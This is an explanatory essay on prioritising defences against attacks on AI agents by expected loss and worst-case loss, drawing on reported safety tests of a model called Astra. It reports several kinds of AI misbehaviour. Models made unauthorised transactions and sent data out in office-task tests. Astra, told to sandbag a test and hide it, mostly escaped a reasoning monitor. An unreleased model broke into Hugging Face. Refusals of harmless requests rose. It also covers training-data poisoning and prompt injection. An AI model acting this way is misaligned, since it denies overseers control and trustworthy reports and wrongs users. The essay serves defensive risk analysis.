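Success rates can hide the same problem. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to plant instructions, averaged over queries. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who could send 1,000 queries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A team should distrust any success rate in its table that is listed without the number of attempts allowed.

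Records can also be too short. Class D succeeds 0.06 times a year, so a five-year log has a 74% chance of containing no success. By the rule for zero finds, the log would have to run for about 50 years without a loss to be good evidence that the guess is too high. The team can check whether its log is long enough by comparing the log's age with the expected gap between incidents. It should count that age from the last major model upgrade if the upgrade changed which attacks work.

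The last cause is that attackers save expensive methods for valuable targets, because a method loses its value once a defender notices and blocks it. Suppose a method costs $200,000 to develop and each use has an even chance of exposing it. The attacker can expect two uses, so each must bring in more than $100,000 to make a profit, and the attacker won't use the method on ordinary accounts.

Severity estimates based on the average customer can also be too low when attackers choose their targets carefully. Suppose 999 customers have agents that each control $10,000, one customer has an agent that controls $10 million, and every known incident has involved a low-effort method and an ordinary account. The average customer's agent controls about $20,000, but an attacker who picks the richest target takes 500 times that.

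### The worst 5% of years

An attack that costs $100,000 every month has the same expected yearly loss as one that costs $20 million about every 17 years. A team can tell them apart by looking at the losses in individual years instead of the average.

If successes in class D happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−0.06), or about 94.2%. The other 5.8% of years, which include all of the worst 5%, each contain at least one success and cost at least $20 million.

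Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, here the worst 5% of years. Class D's expected loss of $1.2 million a year comes entirely from the 5.8% of years with a success. About 0.82% of all years have a single success but fall outside the worst 5%, so the team subtracts their contribution and divides the rest by 5%:

CVaR = ($1.2 million − 0.0082 × $20 million) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $20.7 million

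The result is slightly above $20 million because a few years contain two successes.

A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the loss that a chosen share of years will not exceed. For class D it is zero at 94% and $20 million at 95%, so a change of one percentage point determines whether it shows any loss. CVaR changes little, from $20.0 million for the worst 6% of years to $20.7 million for the worst 5%.

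| Class | Expected loss per year | Average of the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| A. Harmful requests shown as images | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| B. Injected images that an agent reads | $600,000 | $770,000 |
| C. Adversarial perturbations | $24,000 | $77,000 |
| D. Poisoned training data | $1,200,000 | $20,700,000 |

Class D is twice as costly as class B by expected loss and about 27 times as costly by CVaR. But the calculation relies on a guessed attempt rate. If attackers try only 0.0001 times a month, class D's CVaR falls to $240,000, well below class B's. For any class that causes a loss in fewer than 5% of years, this CVaR is simply 20 times the expected loss. Ranking by CVaR therefore raises rare classes relative to common ones, but it can't change the order of two rare ones.

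### The case for common attacks first

Classes A and B cost the service about $60,000 in an ordinary month. If the team introduces payment approval, it can see within weeks whether losses have fallen, and it can use each attack that gets past the approver to improve the check. Defences against class D provide no such feedback, because in most years the service would have lost nothing to poisoning anyway, so the accounts don't show whether a data check works.

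The estimates are just as hard to correct. One expert may expect an attempt at class D every eight years and another every 800, and five years without an attempt would be consistent with both estimates. If an expert overstated the frequency of class B attempts tenfold, the error would be clear within a month. People who estimate rare disasters can therefore exaggerate, even in good faith, without learning that they did.

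A team could also spend its whole budget on imagined disasters while real payments keep going to thieves. A colleague might propose a class E that does $20 billion of damage and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each month. Its expected loss is $200,000 a month, twice class D's, and nobody can refute the estimate. Another colleague can then propose a class F in the same way.

Common attacks may give warning of severe ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, argues that small-scale biological, chemical and cyber misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. On that view, a team that watches everyday abuse closely will have time to react. The commentary limits this argument to models that a company offers over the internet and can withdraw, since downloaded models cannot be recalled.

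### The case for severe attacks first

Ranking attacks by expected loss makes sense only if good years can pay for bad ones. Suppose the service belongs to a firm that earns $5 million a year and has $15 million in reserve. Its earnings exceed an expected loss of $1.2 million a year, but one successful class D attack would bankrupt it, and the chance of at least one in ten years is 45%. After bankruptcy, the firm would have no later years in which to make up the loss. Later profits also cannot undo a death or recover medical records that someone has copied and published.

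A severe attack may come without smaller incidents first. An attacker may save an expensive method for one valuable target, and a poisoned model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Some defences also have to be in place before the attack. A team that starts checking its training data after a loss still has to find the planted examples and retrain the model.

Records of past attempts can quickly lose their value when software takes over work that used to need experts. Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for offensive cyber skills, gave OpenAI's Astra model 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Across all of Irregular's tests, each success cost about a third as much as it did with Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened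 target. In a separate test by OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release.

These attacks targeted software, so they don't give a rate for attacks through images, but they show how far one model generation can cut an attacker's effort. Developers can be surprised too. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest danger level in the company's rules. It had come to that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. A defender who ranked attacks by last year's counts would have had no sign of the change.

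### Where the two cases part

Both sides could accept every figure in the table except those for class D. They disagree about how far to trust an estimate that is not based on any observations, and about whether the firm could recover from the loss.

A team can partly check some of these estimates without waiting for an attack. Class D's expected loss is the product of the attempt rate, the success rate and the loss from a successful attack, and the team can test the last two. It can put harmless marked scans into its own data supply and count how many reach the training set, which helps to estimate the success rate. It can estimate the loss by working out what a poisoned model could approve before anyone noticed. The attempt rate remains a guess, and for the $20 billion class E, all three numbers are guesses.

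This suggests giving a rare class special treatment only if someone has demonstrated the attack from start to finish in a test, on the team's own system or a similar one. Class D could meet this requirement, but class E would not. The rule will miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a team can't use a ranking to allocate money to those anyway.

If the firm could survive a loss, it can learn from the first one, which strengthens the case for putting defences against common attacks first. Waiting for data makes no sense when the firm wouldn't survive the first loss to learn from it. Insurance can make a financial loss recoverable, but not a death. The most defensible policy is probably to rank attacks that cause recoverable losses by expected loss, and to provide some defence against any demonstrated attack that could cause an unrecoverable one, however rare it is.

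### Floors, reserves and separate lists

A severity floor turns that policy into a rule. For instance, every demonstrated class of attack in which one success could cost more than $10 million gets at least one working defence, however rare the attacks are. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale has a similar floor, and one sufficiently dangerous output can raise a jailbreak's level further even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

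In the four-class example, the floor would commit the service to spending $240,000 a year on data checks. If attackers try only once in 833 years, those checks save about $3,600 a year. People can also manipulate the rule. A class with an estimated loss of $9 million gets nothing, so anyone who wants money for it has a reason to argue that the loss is $11 million. A manager who wants to save money can split a class above the threshold into smaller ones that fall below it.

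The team can also reserve a share of the budget for attack classes without data. In the earlier example, 15% of the $28,000 monthly budget would be $4,200. At the image filter's return of 3.0, reserving that money gives up as much as $12,600 a month in avoided losses. The reserve is too small for data checks, but it could pay someone to search 10,000 recordings for hidden commands. That would give the team a count without a detector, so it could decide whether to build one. The main weakness of a reserve is that managers will borrow from it in a bad month. The team may also spend it every year on whichever disaster its most persuasive member fears, so it helps to limit the money to questions that can be answered.

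A team can keep separate lists for common and catastrophic attacks, ranking the first by expected loss and the second by CVaR or the chance of ruin, so it doesn't have to compare class D with class A at every meeting. But whoever splits the budget between the lists, say 70 to 30, still makes an implicit judgement about how much rare harm matters relative to common harm.

Separate lists can also undervalue a defence that reduces losses on both. A defence that costs $10,000 a month and avoids $8,000 of losses on each list looks like a waste on either one, although its overall return is 1.6. Attack classes can also change lists without anyone noticing. Injected images belong with the common attacks while one success costs $10,000, but they belong with the severe ones once the agent controls the payroll.

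### Worst-case measures in testing

CVaR measures losses in the worst years, and a tester can measure the worst attempts in the same way. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attacks, used a similar measure for planted instructions. It used 1,810 attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, which was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

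The 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.21% from OpenAI's internal test, because the two tests used different attacks and different ways of counting. A team should use the way of counting that matches how many attempts its own attackers get. Someone who plants an instruction in one invoice may get a single attempt, while a jailbreaker with a free account may get hundreds.

Worst-case testing is expensive. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated jailbreak testing took 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing for the model under attack. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $400,000. The result is still only the worst that these testers found, and a real attacker may do better with a method they didn't try.

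### Limits on what a fooled system can do

Limits on the system have an advantage over the other remedies because a team can install them without knowing the attack or its frequency. Suppose software pauses the invoice assistant's approvals at $1 million until a person reviews them. If a poisoned model could previously approve $20 million of false invoices, the loss per successful attack falls to $1 million, and the CVaR falls from $20.7 million to about $1 million. The same limit works against a doctored image or a hidden sound.

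Sun and colleagues propose dividing a multimodal system into compartments so that an attacker who takes over one part can't reach the rest. They would also add a circuit breaker that shuts the system down when other defences fail, and they propose a threshold for triggering it.

The limit will slow work because legitimate invoices will reach it too. A circuit breaker also adds a risk, because an attacker who learns what triggers it could shut down the service. An accounts department can tolerate an outage more easily than a hospital can.

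Limits fail most easily when the model has to enforce them on itself. OpenAI tested this in simulated office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could all be completed safely. It measured how often models did something unintended, with and without written instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no approval instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol, with them | Astra, no approval instructions | Astra, with them |
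|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The instructions helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests, and its rate for data leaks did not improve. These rates measure mistakes, not successful attacks. But an attacker could exploit a model that sometimes fails to ask for approval, so the payment software has to enforce the limit.

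### Danger thresholds at AI developers

AI developers apply a severity-first rule on a much larger scale. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets High and Critical capability levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

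The Astra system card gives the definitions for biology and cyberattacks:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a person |
| Cyber | Not defined in the card | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

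A model can cross these thresholds before any attack has occurred. OpenAI tests what the model can do and acts on the result, so it doesn't have to rely on a short record of past attacks. It considers likelihood afterwards, when it evaluates whether severe harm could occur with its safeguards in place.

When its biology results were uncertain, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for the High level. One of the three, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, had a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct because a refusal may conceal knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High, though it says further laboratory studies might change this.

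OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The company's threat model focuses on three disasters: an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used systems, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that causes billions in losses. A short list like this partly addresses the worry that imagined disasters can absorb any budget.

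A firm that uses the model needs its own severity threshold, because the developer's thresholds are very high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The $20 million loss that bankrupts the invented firm is a fiftieth of that dollar threshold.

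Stricter defences also block some legitimate users. In OpenAI's biology tests, unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, but refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found a larger increase in its own test, from 1% to 4.7%. Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse.

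Security staff often need to build a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks, while a version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback with Fable 5. It set a wider safety margin than for its earlier models, so Fable 5's filters block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

A Critical rating also doesn't keep a model off the market, but it determines who gets access and under what controls. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave selected customers it had vetted a model designed to look for software flaws and write attacks that use them.

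The main weakness of such thresholds is that it is hard to measure whether a model has reached them. OpenAI admits that setting the lines for its newest biology tests is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The commentary quoted above calls the High level for cyber vague. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Astra was following instructions, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this covertly.

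### Tests with images and sound

In the Astra card's short section on vision, OpenAI measured how often the model answered safely when given forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did slightly worse on hateful content, which could be chance. OpenAI has used this set of tests since it launched ChatGPT Agent.

These tests are separate from the biological and cyber safeguards. The card describes those safeguards at length, including refusal training, automatic monitors, searches for new jailbreaks and attacks by four outside firms, but it describes no test of them with images or sound. One of the biology tests includes pictures with some of its questions, but it measures whether the model can solve laboratory problems, not whether a picture could get a forbidden answer past the safeguards.

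OpenAI also has an internal report with details it doesn't publish, so it may have run such tests. Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions included agents that operate a computer. Some of those agents may have read instructions from the screen, but the card doesn't give separate results for images.

OpenAI trains classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it prepares an answer. This safeguard might work on any kind of input, because the model produces activations whether a request arrives as text or as a picture. But in two models tested in the video experiments described earlier, harmful videos produced activations more like those of harmless inputs than harmful pictures did. A classifier trained mainly on typed requests could therefore miss the same request in a video.

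A defender should not copy the card's jailbreak figures into an image or audio row. Tested without its production filters, Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in the most severe biological category and 91.5% of cyber attacks in a fixed set of prompts. Neither figure measures how it would respond to those prompts as pictures or speech. OpenAI could test this fairly easily, since it already has the prompts and the graders. A team that pays for access to the model can run a smaller test with a hundred harmful requests from its own field, sending each as text, as a picture and, if the product accepts it, as speech.

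### Events that force a new ranking

All the remedies above depend on estimates that go out of date. A team can write down in advance which events oblige it to rank again:

- The supplier changes the model.
- The agent gets a new tool, a new source of data or a higher spending limit.
- Someone publishes a working attack, or software that automates one.
- A detector misses test attacks that it used to catch.
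- A similar system elsewhere suffers a serious incident.
- Six months pass without any of these.

European rules contain a comparable list for developers. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed to check at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

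Such events can disrupt a developer's work, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company separately found that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI responded by changing several safety practices and starting to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

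The evidence about Astra came from tests before release, so OpenAI could act before anyone outside had used the model. The break-in was discovered only after it had done harm. Triggers based on tests and planned changes are therefore more useful than triggers based on incidents. At worst, a team relying on incidents starts defending against class D only after it has lost the $20 million.

Too many triggers cause a different failure. If a supplier updates its model every month and each update means a week of work, the team will soon start to approve the old ranking without looking at it. The team can save effort by recalculating only what the event affects, such as success rates when the model changes or frequencies when a tool is published.

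A change in permissions affects severity, which the team can recalculate before the change takes effect. Suppose the invoice team wants to raise the largest payment its assistant can make from $40,000 to $400,000. If the supplier or the bank still catches 70% of false bank details in time, the loss per successful attack would rise from $12,350 to as much as $120,350. The team can compare that figure with the cost of a second approver before raising the limit.
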